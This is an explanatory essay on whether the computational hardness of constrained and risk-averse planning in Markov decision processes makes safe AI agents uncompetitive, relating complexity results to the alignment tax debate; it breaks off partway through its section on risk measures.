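# Does the computational hardness of planning make risk-averse and constrained AI agents uncompetitive?

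## The argument that safe planning costs too much, and the terms it uses

Planning is the computation in which an AI agent takes a description of a task and searches for a rule of action that does well at it. Doing well usually means earning the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over many runs. To make the agent safe, a designer can add a constraint, such as a limit on expected accidents, or make the agent risk-averse, so that bad outcomes count for more than they do in a plain average. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, contains proofs that some planning problems become much harder with such a requirement. Some people conclude from these proofs that safe agents will plan more slowly or less well than agents without these requirements, and will therefore lose to them in economic competition.

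### One delivery, two routes

A delivery robot chooses between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has an expected accident cost of 0.3 (for example, if three trips in ten end in a minor collision of cost 1). The slow route earns a reward of 4 and has no accident cost. The operator allows an expected accident cost of up to 0.1 per delivery.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected accident cost | Within the budget of 0.1? |
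|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.3 | No |
| Always slow | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast on one delivery in three, drawn by lot | 6 | 0.1 | Yes |

Without a budget, the robot takes the fast route every time. With the budget, a robot that must always make the same choice has to take the slow route, and earns 4. A robot that may choose at random can take the fast route a third of the time, which uses the budget exactly, and earns 6 on average. Because the budget limits an average, individual deliveries may still end in a collision. Other constraints forbid exceeding the budget in any run, or limit the probability of exceeding it.

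Researchers model such choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The robot's MDP is about as small as an MDP can be, since the robot acts in only one state, the depot, and has two actions there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation, while a randomized policy may choose at random.

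Real tasks run over many steps, and an action now changes what the agent can do later. Suppose the robot has two deliveries in a day and a weak battery. After a trip on the fast route, the battery is low half the time, and a robot with a low battery can use only the slow route. The standard planning method, backward induction, starts from the last delivery, where a charged robot earns at most 10 and one with a low battery earns 4. On the first delivery, the fast route earns 10 and then either 10 or 4 with equal probability, for an expected total of 17. The slow route earns 4 and keeps the battery charged, for a total of 14. So the best plan is to take the fast route whenever the battery allows.

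The general form of this calculation is the Bellman recursion, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ]

Here V_h(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from step h onwards, starting in state s. The immediate reward for action a is r(s, a), the probability that a leads from s to s′ is P(s′ | s, a), and V is zero after the last step. For each combination of step, state and action, the computer adds up S terms, one for every possible next state, so with H steps, S states and A actions the running time is of order H·S²·A. With 100 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about a billion elementary operations, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. The same problem has 10 to the power of 100,000 deterministic policies. Backward induction can skip nearly all of them because the best action in a state does not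 depend on how the agent got there.

A budget for the whole day removes that independence. Suppose the operator allows an expected accident cost of 0.3 for the two deliveries together. The plan above exceeds this at 0.45, with 0.3 from the first trip and another 0.3 from the second on the half of all days when the battery is still charged. The robot must give up speed somewhere, and whether it should do so on the second trip depends on what it does on the first. But backward induction settles the second trip before the first, so when run on reward alone, it cannot compare giving up speed on one trip with giving it up on the other.

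An MDP with costs and a budget of this kind is a constrained MDP. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the foundational treatment, and most work on safe reinforcement learning (learning to act by trial and error under safety limits) builds on it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as finding the policy π that maximises the expected total reward J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is the budget. There may be several costs, each with its own budget. The survey attributes the need for randomized policies to having several constraints, because a deterministic policy may be unable to meet all the bounds exactly. In the robot example, a single constraint is enough to create that need, because no deterministic policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.1.

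### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the computing time grows as the input gets longer. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Maximising expected reward in an MDP is in P if the input lists every state, action and time step, because H·S²·A is polynomial in the size of that list. For an input of size 50, an algorithm that needs n² operations takes 2,500, while an exponential algorithm that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10¹⁵.

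The class NP contains yes-or-no problems in which every correct "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a given constrained MDP has a deterministic policy with a reward of at least 14 and a cost of at most 0.3. The policy itself serves as the proof, because a single backward pass computes its reward and cost. Finding such a policy may still be slow. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP.

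A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. To prove that a planning problem is NP-hard, theorists show how to quickly translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into a planning task with the same answer. A fast planner would then give a fast way to solve the known problem, so no such planner exists unless P = NP.

A planning problem can have a very large number of candidate plans and still be easy to solve. The unconstrained problem above has 10 to the power of 100,000 deterministic policies, and a laptop solves it in seconds. Hardness depends on whether some structure in the problem lets an algorithm skip most of the candidates, and only a proof or an algorithm can settle that.

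NP-hard problems also differ in how much of their difficulty comes from large numbers. In the knapsack problem, a packer has items with values and weights and wants the most valuable load that a bag can carry. This closely resembles the robot's problem, with value in place of reward and weight in place of accident cost. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but a simple method works well when the numbers are small. For each weight from zero up to the limit, it fills in a table with the best value reachable using the first item, then the first two, and so on. With 100 items and a limit of 1,000 grams, the table has about 100,000 entries. If the limit were a 30-digit number, the table would need about 10³² entries, although the input would be only a little longer. NP-hard problems like this one, which may become easy when their numbers are small, are called weakly NP-hard.

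Strongly NP-hard problems stay hard even when the numbers in them are small. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard even when every distance is either 1 or 2. A designer who measures accident costs to the nearest thousandth is in effect working with small numbers, and may well be able to solve a weakly NP-hard planning problem with a table, but coarser units alone do not help with a strongly NP-hard one.

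NP-hardness is a worst-case property of an infinite family of instances. It means that any fast algorithm must fail on some of them, but it does not show whether a given robot will meet those instances. A single instance, such as the choice between two routes, cannot be NP-hard. The theorem also applies only to algorithms that give exact answers in polynomial time on every input. Researchers have found provably shortest tours through thousands of cities by using methods whose running time can become impractically long on some inputs. For some NP-hard problems, though, even an approximately optimal answer is NP-hard to find. Whether a safe planner can avoid the hardness by giving up one of these conditions has to be worked out for each kind of constraint.

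### Three costs of a safe plan

The robot's earnings fall from 10 to 4 after the operator introduces the budget. This loss has parts with different causes, and computational hardness can explain only some of those parts. Someone who compares only the earnings before and after might attribute the whole loss to safety.

The price of the constraint is how much less reward the best constrained policy earns than the best unconstrained one. In the example it is 10 − 6 = 4. Neither a proof that P = NP nor an infinitely fast computer would reduce it, because no policy within the budget earns more than 6. The constraint lowers expected accident cost from 0.3 to 0.1. Whether that is worth giving up 4 units of reward depends on how much it matters to avoid accidents, not on the algorithms used.

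Extra computation is the additional computing needed to find a constrained or risk-averse policy. It is negligible when an agent chooses between two routes. For a robot that makes thousands of linked decisions under one shared budget, it might be negligible or enormous, depending on the form of the constraint and whether the robot may choose actions at random.

Approximation loss is the reward lost because the agent uses a policy it can find instead of the best one that meets the constraint. Suppose the operator allows randomized policies, but the robot's software searches only deterministic ones. The robot then earns 4 where 6 was available, an approximation loss of 2. If a regulator instead forbids randomizing over accident risk, 4 is the best achievable reward, so the price of the constraint is 6 and the approximation loss is zero. An observed loss therefore can't be divided between the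 two from the robot's earnings alone, without knowing which policies were permitted.

Hardness can require extra computation and cause approximation loss, and a designer can often trade one for the other by stopping the search early or letting it run longer. A constraint can also lower the performance of a perfect planner, and hardness does not cause that loss. When a safe system does worse than an unsafe one, the result supports the computational argument only if someone has first subtracted that loss from the gap.

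### The alignment tax

The idea that safe AI systems might cost too much to compete comes from a different discussion, about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. People in that discussion usually call this cost the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The cost includes developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If alignment removes all of the system's performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all.

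*pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post written when language-model assistants were new, traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. Yudkowsky's version was about development time. His 2017 Alignment Forum page, *aligning adds time*, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One is responsible and keeps its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every possible shortcut. He proposed that the responsible project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

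He based his argument on engineering. NASA has produced nearly bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and most of the expense of a rocket goes into preventing it from exploding. A careful AI project would need longer tests, more monitoring, and human approval of major steps, which would limit how fast the system can work. His argument does not involve computational complexity. One item on his list, the quick solutions a team must reject because they might blow up the rocket, is a price of the constraint in the sense above.

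In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano turned the worry into a requirement that alignment methods be "competitive", meaning that they need little extra data or computation and do not rule out useful techniques. He observed that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building something else, such as a spreadsheet, so what matters is how much one has to sacrifice. By his precise criterion, a method succeeds if the fraction of resources that goes into alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. He argued that developers cannot unilaterally adopt methods that fall short of this, because by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. He thought society would make some sacrifice for reliable alignment, but that coordination gets harder as the sacrifice grows.

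Others divided the tax into measurable kinds. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, used the term to mean a loss of performance. The researchers gave language models of different sizes a long prompt of helpful, polite example conversations, then tested them on programming tasks. The smaller models did worse with the prompt, and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. Askell and colleagues added that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance. A prompt is a very light intervention, and the experiment did not require any model to plan within a budget, so the paper is relevant here as part of the term's history.

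Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, distinguished performance taxes from development taxes (researchers' time, human feedback, computing for training) and time-to-deployment taxes in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He also proposed a common unit for the first. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to recover the performance of the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. One that must generate four answers on a tenth of its tasks has a tax of 30%. (The post has 40%, which counts the first of the four answers as extra.)

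Leike's unit expresses lost performance as the extra computing needed to recover it, given as a single percentage. A hardness theorem could show that no single percentage describes the tax. Suppose that unconstrained planning takes n² operations and that exact constrained planning takes 2ⁿ. The constrained planner then needs about ten times as many operations for n = 10, and about 450 billion times as many for n = 50. This overhead grows as the agent takes on larger problems, whereas Christiano asked for one that shrinks. Experience can reduce an engineering overhead of 50%, but if the hardness is real and unavoidable, experience will not remove it.

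### The argument in four premises

Put together, the two lines of thought give the following argument.

1. Planning under safety constraints or risk measures is harder than maximising expected reward.
2. The hardness survives the relaxations and approximations that a designer would accept.
3. Rivals that plan without constraints face no comparable hardness.
4. The resulting cost is large enough to lose a competition.

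If all four premises hold, constrained and risk-averse agents lose to agents that simply maximise expected reward because of the computation that safety requires. Complexity theory and the study of algorithms bear on the first three premises. The fourth is a claim about markets and other contests, and its background is the discussion of the alignment tax. Christiano, Leike, and Askell and colleagues discuss a tax that may have any origin. None of them derives it from the hardness of planning, so they do not make the whole argument.

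The claim that safe planning is harder is the part of the argument that theorems support, but it is true only for some ways of making an agent safe. When the constraint limits expected cost and the agent may randomize, planning in a fully listed MDP reduces to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. Finding the best policy is harder for other combinations of constraint and policy. It is also harder for some risk measures, which are formulas that give bad outcomes more than their average weight, but not for others. The argument can still start from this narrower claim, provided that people need the kinds of safety that make planning harder.

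Whether planning stays hard after the problem is relaxed depends on how much relaxation the designer can accept. An operator who set a budget of 0.1 may not mind 0.101, and may be content with a plan that earns 99% of the best possible reward. If such a small concession makes planning fast, the operator didn't need to solve the hard problem. Some limits allow less slack. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that exceeding a robot arm's maximum torque even once can cause irreversible damage to the hardware, so a limit on average torque would not be enough. Even then, the designer may be able to set the limit somewhat below the breaking point and accept a less ambitious plan, which gives up more reward but may reduce the computation.

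The argument requires the unconstrained rival's planning problem to be easier than the safe agent's, so proving that the safe agent's problem is hard is not enough. This premise about rivals is easy to overlook because complexity results typically compare constrained and unconstrained problems of the same form, and in the textbook form the unconstrained problem is in P. That form assumes a complete list of states. A warehouse described by 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ possible states, roughly 10¹⁵, and a running time proportional to the square of that number is impractical. If the unconstrained rival cannot compute its best plan either, both agents rely on shortcuts, and the theorems about exact planning no longer show which of them will do better.

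*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date, which helps define what it means to lose a competition. Approximation loss makes an agent less competitive in performance. Extra computation raises its cost if it runs on more machines, and delays the date at which a plan is ready if it does not. How much approximation loss or extra computation an agent can bear depends on the setting. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for language models sold through an API, because customers can switch supplier so easily, but he could imagine a tenfold or hundredfold tax being acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and do not compete in a market. Comparing a complexity result with these figures requires knowing how large the problems are, how the instances that arise in practice compare with the worst ones, and how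 much reward a good shortcut loses.

That last step depends on a change of meaning. "Harder" in the first premise refers to the worst case over inputs of unlimited size, while "cost" in the fourth refers to typical tasks of limited size. Even if the theorems are all true, a city's delivery robots could still plan within their budget in a few seconds. Conversely, a problem in P may take too long to solve for a robot that has a tenth of a second to brake. The premises may also hold for some applications and not others, in which case the argument would give a reason to expect trouble in particular industries but would not support a conclusion about safe agents in general.

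Refuting the argument also wouldn't show that safe agents are competitive. The robot that draws lots has no computational problem, yet it earns 6 while its reckless competitor earns 10. Either a gap like that or the longer development time that Yudkowsky had in mind can put a firm out of business. A faster algorithm would fix neither of these disadvantages. They need other remedies, such as liability for accidents or common safety rules.

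### Claims about agreement and verification

Two papers from 2025 also use complexity theory to argue that alignment faces fundamental barriers, but the tasks they analyse are different. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies how many messages people and AI systems with different prior beliefs must exchange before they approximately agree, with high probability, about the value of a set of objectives. For two agents and one task, his upper bound grows in proportion to the number of task states, which is often exponential in the length of the task's description. The bound holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. It measures communication, which an agent doesn't need if its owner has already written down the reward, costs and budget, though its planning problem may be just as hard.

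Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which makes it the complement of an NP-complete problem. A single harmful input proves a policy unsafe, but there is in general no known short proof that no harmful input exists. A verifier must handle any policy it is given, such as a large neural network, whereas a planner can limit itself to policies whose safety is easy to establish, as the robot does when it takes the slow route. If buyers or regulators demanded proof of safety from careful firms but not from careless ones, verification would also add to the alignment tax, but that cost would come from checking plans and would arise even if plans were easy to find.

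## Which safety constraints make planning hard

The first premise, that safety constraints make planning harder, holds for some kinds of constraint but not others. It is false for the simplest kind, a ban on certain actions or states.

### Banned actions and states

With 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans. If safety rules fix ten of the decisions, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans remain, and a planner that tries every plan finishes about a thousand times faster. Backward induction also gets a little faster, because it compares only the permitted actions in each state.

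Banned states require some preprocessing before planning. If a robot must never enter a stairwell, the planner first deletes every action that has any chance of leading there. This may leave another state, such as a slippery landing, with no actions. The planner then bans the landing too and repeats the procedure. Each repetition removes at least one more state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. The result is an ordinary MDP, smaller than the original.

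Planning with bans stays easy because the planner can check each action separately, without knowing what the agent did earlier or will do later. Having fewer plans to choose from isn't the reason, since a budget also rules out plans and can still make the best remaining one much harder to find. However, a ban can sacrifice more reward than a budget. The delivery robot would earn less reward if the fast route were banned than if it had a budget it could meet by choosing its route at random.

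### Four kinds of budget

McMahan (2025) formally defines the common budget constraints in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Let c₁, c₂, …, c_H be the costs of the H steps of a run, C their sum, and B the budget.

- An expected-cost constraint requires E[C] ≤ B. The average over many runs must stay within the budget.
- An almost-sure constraint requires P(C ≤ B) = 1. The total must stay within the budget in every run that can occur.
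- An anytime constraint requires P(c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t) = 1. The running total must stay within the budget at every moment of every run.
- A chance constraint requires P(C > B) ≤ δ, where δ is a stated probability such as 5%.

A policy whose total cost is 30 in 90% of runs and 80 in the other 10% has an expected cost of 35. With a budget of 50, it meets the expected-cost constraint and a chance constraint with δ = 10%, but it violates the almost-sure constraint.

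Almost-sure and anytime constraints differ only if some costs are negative, because otherwise the running total never falls. For a car's fuel consumption, refuelling counts as a negative cost. If a car with a 50-litre tank burns 60 litres and then refuels with 40, its net consumption is 20 litres, which is within the budget at the end of the trip. But the car would run out of fuel before refuelling, so the plan violates the anytime constraint.

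### A knapsack problem inside the planner

Suppose a robot inspects a nuclear plant and its electronics fail above a total radiation dose of 50. It passes three rooms in order and can enter or skip each one.

| Room | Reward for entering | Dose | Reward per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Third | 120 | 30 | 4 |

The budget rules out only one of the eight plans, which is to enter all three rooms for a dose of 60. The best of the other seven is to skip the first room and enter the second and third, for a reward of 220 and a dose of exactly 50. A natural shortcut is to choose rooms in order of reward per unit of dose. The first room has the highest ratio, so the robot chooses it and then the second, after which the third no longer fits the budget, and it earns only 160.

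This is the knapsack problem, with rooms as items and dose as weight. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this correspondence to prove that planning is hard. They write each item of a knapsack problem as one step of an MDP with a single state and two actions. One action packs the item, which earns its value and uses up budget equal to its weight. The other skips the item, which earns nothing and uses no budget. The total budget is the bag's capacity. This translation takes time proportional to the number of items, and the best policy shows which items to pack. A planner that quickly found the exact best policy for every such MDP would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

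McMahan and Zhu proved that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) even with one state, two actions, and deterministic whole-number rewards and costs. Because this environment is so simple, the difficulty must come from the shared budget. The rewards and costs in the proof change from step to step, but the problem stays hard when they don't, provided the MDP has more states than steps.

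Nothing in the construction is random, so each deterministic policy has a single total cost, which equals its average cost, and it exceeds the budget with probability 0 or 1. All four kinds of budget therefore permit the same deterministic policies (for any δ below 1), and finding the best one is NP-hard under each. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a similar knapsack chain for chance constraints, in which later costs and rewards count for less.

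The knapsack problem is only weakly NP-hard, and the table method for small numbers carries over to planning. The planner adds the cost so far, c, to the description of the state and runs backward induction on the pairs (s, c):

V_h(s, c) = max over a with c + c_h(s, a) ≤ B of [ r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′, c + c_h(s, a)) ]

For the inspection robot, c can take only six values, from 0 to 50 in steps of 10. In general, if D different running totals can occur and each action has a fixed cost, planning takes on the order of H·S²·A·D operations, D times as many as unconstrained planning. With 1,000 possible totals, a billion operations become a trillion.

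The size of D depends on how finely the designer measures costs. McMahan and Zhu prove that, for a single budget, D is at most H·2^(k+1) when every cost fits into k binary digits. With H = 100 steps and k = 10 digits, this bound is about 200,000. They note that real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so their method takes polynomial time on any real system, but that it can still require a prohibitive amount of computation. For 64 digits, the bound is about 4 × 10²¹.

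### What randomizing changes

If the inspection robot's budget limits only the average dose and the robot may choose at random, it can enter the first two rooms on every run and the third on two runs out of three. The average dose is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, and the average reward is 60 + 100 + 80 = 240, which is more than any deterministic plan within the budget earns. Choosing rooms by reward per unit of dose, which failed before, now gives the best policy. For larger MDPs, linear programming can find the best policy. However, the robot's dose is 60 on two runs out of three, so this policy is useless if the electronics fail at a dose of 50.

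Under an almost-sure or anytime constraint, randomizing does not help. McMahan and Zhu prove this by removing the randomness from a policy step by step. If a randomized policy never exceeds the budget, every action it might choose after any possible history must be safe, so the planner can replace each random choice with the possible action that has the highest expected reward from there on. The resulting deterministic policy earns at least as much reward in expectation and never uses more of the budget than the randomized one could have. Planning under these constraints is therefore NP-hard for randomized policies too.

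Solving the expected-cost version with a smaller budget can be a poor substitute for solving the harder problem, as an example from McMahan and Zhu shows. A robot first receives a dose of either 50 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it does. It can then enter a room worth x at a dose of 50, and the budget is again 50. A robot that keeps track of its dose enters only if the first dose was 0, so it never exceeds the budget and earns x/2 on average. The usual policies for expected-cost constraints do not depend on past costs. Under one such policy, the robot enters half the time, which gives an average dose of 50 but a total of 100 in a quarter of all runs. To prevent this, the designer must lower the average budget to 25, and then the robot never enters and earns nothing. The loss can be arbitrarily large because x can be.

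Some designers also have reasons to avoid randomized policies when only the average matters. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) point out that random choices make behaviour harder to reproduce and therefore harder to debug, and that people in medicine often dislike them.

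Randomization also doesn't always make planning easy. Delgrange and colleagues discuss agents that must reach each of several goals with a stated probability. Planning with randomization and memory takes polynomial time for any fixed number of goals, but it is PSPACE-hard when the number of goals is part of the input. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. A policy may need to remember which goals it has already reached, and with 20 goals there are about a million possible combinations.

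### Patrol routes and Hamiltonian cycles

Finding deterministic policies under expected-cost constraints was known to be hard before McMahan and Zhu's theorem. Feinberg (2000) proved it in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* using a different problem, that of deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node exactly once. Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2018) describe the construction in detail in *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures*.

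Suppose a robot patrols five sites joined by one-way roads. Each site is a state, each outgoing road is an action, and the robot always arrives where the road leads. A deterministic policy here picks one outgoing road for each site and never changes it. Starting from its home site, the robot either returns after k steps and repeats the same loop forever, or enters a loop that doesn't include home and never returns.

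Each time the robot leaves home, the departure counts as βᵗ, where t is the number of steps in the future and β is between 0 and 1. A loop of length k gives a total of 1 + βᵏ + β²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − βᵏ). With β = 0.9, a loop of three sites gives about 3.69, a loop of four gives 2.91, and a loop of all five gives 2.44. A robot that never returns has a total of 1. The planner's target is a total of exactly 1/(1 − β⁵), or about 2.44. To enforce this, the reward and the cost can both be set equal to the total, with the reward required to be at least the target and the cost at most the target. A deterministic policy then succeeds if and only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. The same construction works for n sites, so a fast planner for such problems would quickly decide whether any network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is an NP-complete problem.

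The five-site example of Eshragh and colleagues also shows how a randomized policy can meet the requirement without following a Hamiltonian cycle. At home, the robot takes the road to site 4 with probability 0.81 and the road to site 2 with probability 0.19. From site 4 it goes to site 5 and back home, a three-step loop that is too short on its own. From site 2 it goes to site 3 and then moves between the two forever, never returning home. The discounted number of departures from home is 1/(1 − 0.81 × 0.9³). Since 0.81 is 0.9², this equals 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), so mixing the two routes meets the requirement exactly.

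Finding the best policy with one fixed action per state is also NP-hard when a robot must reach a target, such as a charging station, with at least a stated probability. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves this by a reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem. Feinberg's theorem does not apply directly, because in general one cannot rewrite such a requirement as a discounted budget without changing which policies it permits.

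### Two budgets at once

With one budget and fixed costs, a planner can easily find a deterministic policy that meets an expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint, if one exists. McMahan's 2024 paper shows that backward induction finds the policy with the lowest cost, and the planner only has to compare that cost with the budget. A policy found this way is safe but may earn very little reward.

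This fallback is not available with two budgets. Suppose a machine has two motors and must do five jobs that cause wear of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Either motor can do each job, and neither may accumulate more than 15 units of wear. The total is 30, so each motor must take exactly 15, with 7 and 8 on one and 4, 5 and 6 on the other. For a long list of large numbers, deciding whether such an equal split exists is an NP-complete problem called Partition. McMahan and Zhu translated Partition into planning in this way to prove that finding any policy that meets two anytime constraints is NP-hard.

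Accepting a lower reward does not make planning easier, because the planner must still find a safe policy. McMahan and Zhu conclude that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a safe policy within any stated distance of the best reward. Since the wear in the example is fixed, the result also covers deterministic policies under two expected-cost constraints. A randomized policy can meet those constraints by assigning each job by a fair coin toss, which gives each motor an average wear of 15, but one of the motors then exceeds its limit in 15 out of 16 runs. These hard instances also have no slack, because the two limits add up to exactly the total wear. A designer who can allow a small excess has other options.

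### Budgets that may fail with a small probability

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) illustrates chance constraints with a journey from Copenhagen to Kyoto. If travel times are certain, a shortest-path algorithm quickly determines whether the trip can take less than 15 hours. Now suppose that congestion in Singapore causes an hour's delay with a probability of 10%, that other connections carry similar risks, and that the traveller wants a probability above 90% of completing the trip within 15 hours. The plan must then include what to do after each delay, since a traveller who has lost an hour may need to take a riskier connection.

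Haase and Kiefer proved that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete if the agent can never return to an earlier state. If the agent can return, the problem is EXP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. Both results concern only the chance of staying within the budget, so adding a reward to maximise cannot make the problem easier in general.

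Checking a plan against an expected-cost constraint takes a single backward pass, but checking its probability of staying within budget can be hard. Haase and Kiefer showed that deciding whether this probability reaches a threshold is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for a process with no choices left and no repeated states. The probability depends on how all the possible costs add up, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

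Checking whether an agent can keep a budget with certainty can be easier than checking whether it can do so with 95% probability. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that, for non-negative costs, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether some policy keeps a budget with probability 1, while the problem is PSPACE-hard for probability thresholds in general. To guarantee the budget, the planner needs to know only which outcomes are possible, and can plan for the worst of them. At 95%, it may let some unlucky runs fail, and choosing which ones is hard. Maximising reward while keeping a budget with certainty is still NP-hard, as the inspection robot's problem shows.

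Planning under chance constraints is also easier when the numbers are small. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, found that it is NP-hard but solvable in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the values of the numbers rather than in their number of digits. Haase and Kiefer explain why this works for their problem. The planner includes the running total in the state, as in the knapsack table, and solves an ordinary MDP. If the traveller counts whole minutes, the 15-hour limit allows only 901 different totals, from 0 to 900.

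That method depends on costs that are never negative, because otherwise the running total can leave the table and come back. For agents that can refuel and run for an unlimited time, *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that an algorithm for deciding whether an agent can keep such a budget with a given probability would also solve an old problem about number sequences. The problem is to decide whether a sequence ever has a negative term when each term is a fixed weighted sum of the terms before it, as in Fibonacci's. When the paper appeared, nobody knew of an algorithm that could do this for every such sequence. This obstacle disappears if the number of steps is fixed, since a computer can then in principle try every case.

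### The results side by side

These theorems describe the worst instances, and most concern exact optima. Delgrange and colleagues proved that planning with one fixed action per state is NP-complete even with only two objectives, but in the same paper they approximated the trade-offs between objectives for models with tens of thousands of states.

In some cases, though, even approximate answers are hard to compute. One case is finding any safe policy under two strict budgets. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives another, for policies that depend only on the current state and must satisfy constraints on subprocesses. For some fixed margins of error, finding a policy within those margins of both the best reward and the budgets is NP-hard, even if the agent may randomize.

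The first premise is thus true, in the worst case, for every row of the table except the first two.

| Constraint | Permitted policies | Complexity of the exact problem |
|---|---|---|
| Banned actions or states | Deterministic or randomized | Polynomial |
| Expected cost | Randomized | Polynomial, by linear programming |
| Expected cost, one budget | Deterministic | NP-hard |
| Expected cost, two or more budgets | Deterministic | NP-hard even to find a policy within the budgets |
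| Almost-sure or anytime, one budget | Deterministic or randomized | NP-hard, but polynomial if costs have few digits |
| Almost-sure or anytime, two or more budgets | Deterministic or randomized | NP-hard even to find a policy within the budgets |
| Chance, one budget, costs never negative | Deterministic or randomized | Even to decide whether a policy can meet it: PSPACE-complete if states never repeat, EXP-complete if they can |
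| Constraints on subprocesses | Dependent only on the current state, randomized or not | NP-hard even to approximate within some fixed margins |

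## Which kinds of risk aversion make planning hard

A designer can restrict an agent's policies with a budget, or have the agent maximise a risk measure instead of expected reward. Whether a risk measure makes planning harder depends on which one is used. Under most risk measures, the best action depends on how much the agent has already earned, so the planner has to track past earnings. Under one of them, past earnings don't affect the best action, and planning takes about as long as it does for a risk-neutral agent.

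To compare the measures, suppose a robot's day of work earns $100 with 90% probability, $50 with 8% probability, and nothing with 2% probability. The average is $94.

### Variance

Variance describes how widely outcomes spread around their average. For a total reward W, it is

Var(W) = E[W²] − (E[W])²

The robot's day has a variance of 9,200 − 94² = 364. A cautious designer might want the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose variance is at most some limit. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding this policy is NP-hard. The proof uses only the strictest limit, a variance of zero, which requires every run to end with the same total.

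The proof starts from Partition, the equal-split problem from the example of the two motors, which is called subset sum in the paper. Take the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. In the corresponding planning task, a run begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the run ends at once with a total of 0. On tails, the agent passes through six states, one for each number, and in each state it must either gain or lose that number. Since half the runs end with 0, the variance is zero only if the other half also end with 0. The numbers add up to 10, so the agent has to gain 5 and lose 5. It can do this by gaining 3 and 2 and losing 1, 1, 2 and 1.

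Six numbers allow 64 combinations of gains and losses, of which ten work. Sixty numbers allow about 10¹⁸ combinations. A fast test for whether a zero-variance policy exists would also be a fast algorithm for Partition. The proof depends on the coin toss because, without it, any fixed sequence of gains and losses would end with the same total every time and so have zero variance.

Randomizing doesn't help here, though it made planning easy when the budget limited an average. Suppose that on tails the agent gains all six numbers half the time and loses all six the other half. Its average total is 0, but runs that land tails end with 10 or −10, so the variance over all runs is 50. In general, a randomized policy's variance is at least the average variance of the deterministic policies it draws from. So if a randomized policy has zero variance, some deterministic policy it might draw also has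 zero variance, and that policy splits the numbers.

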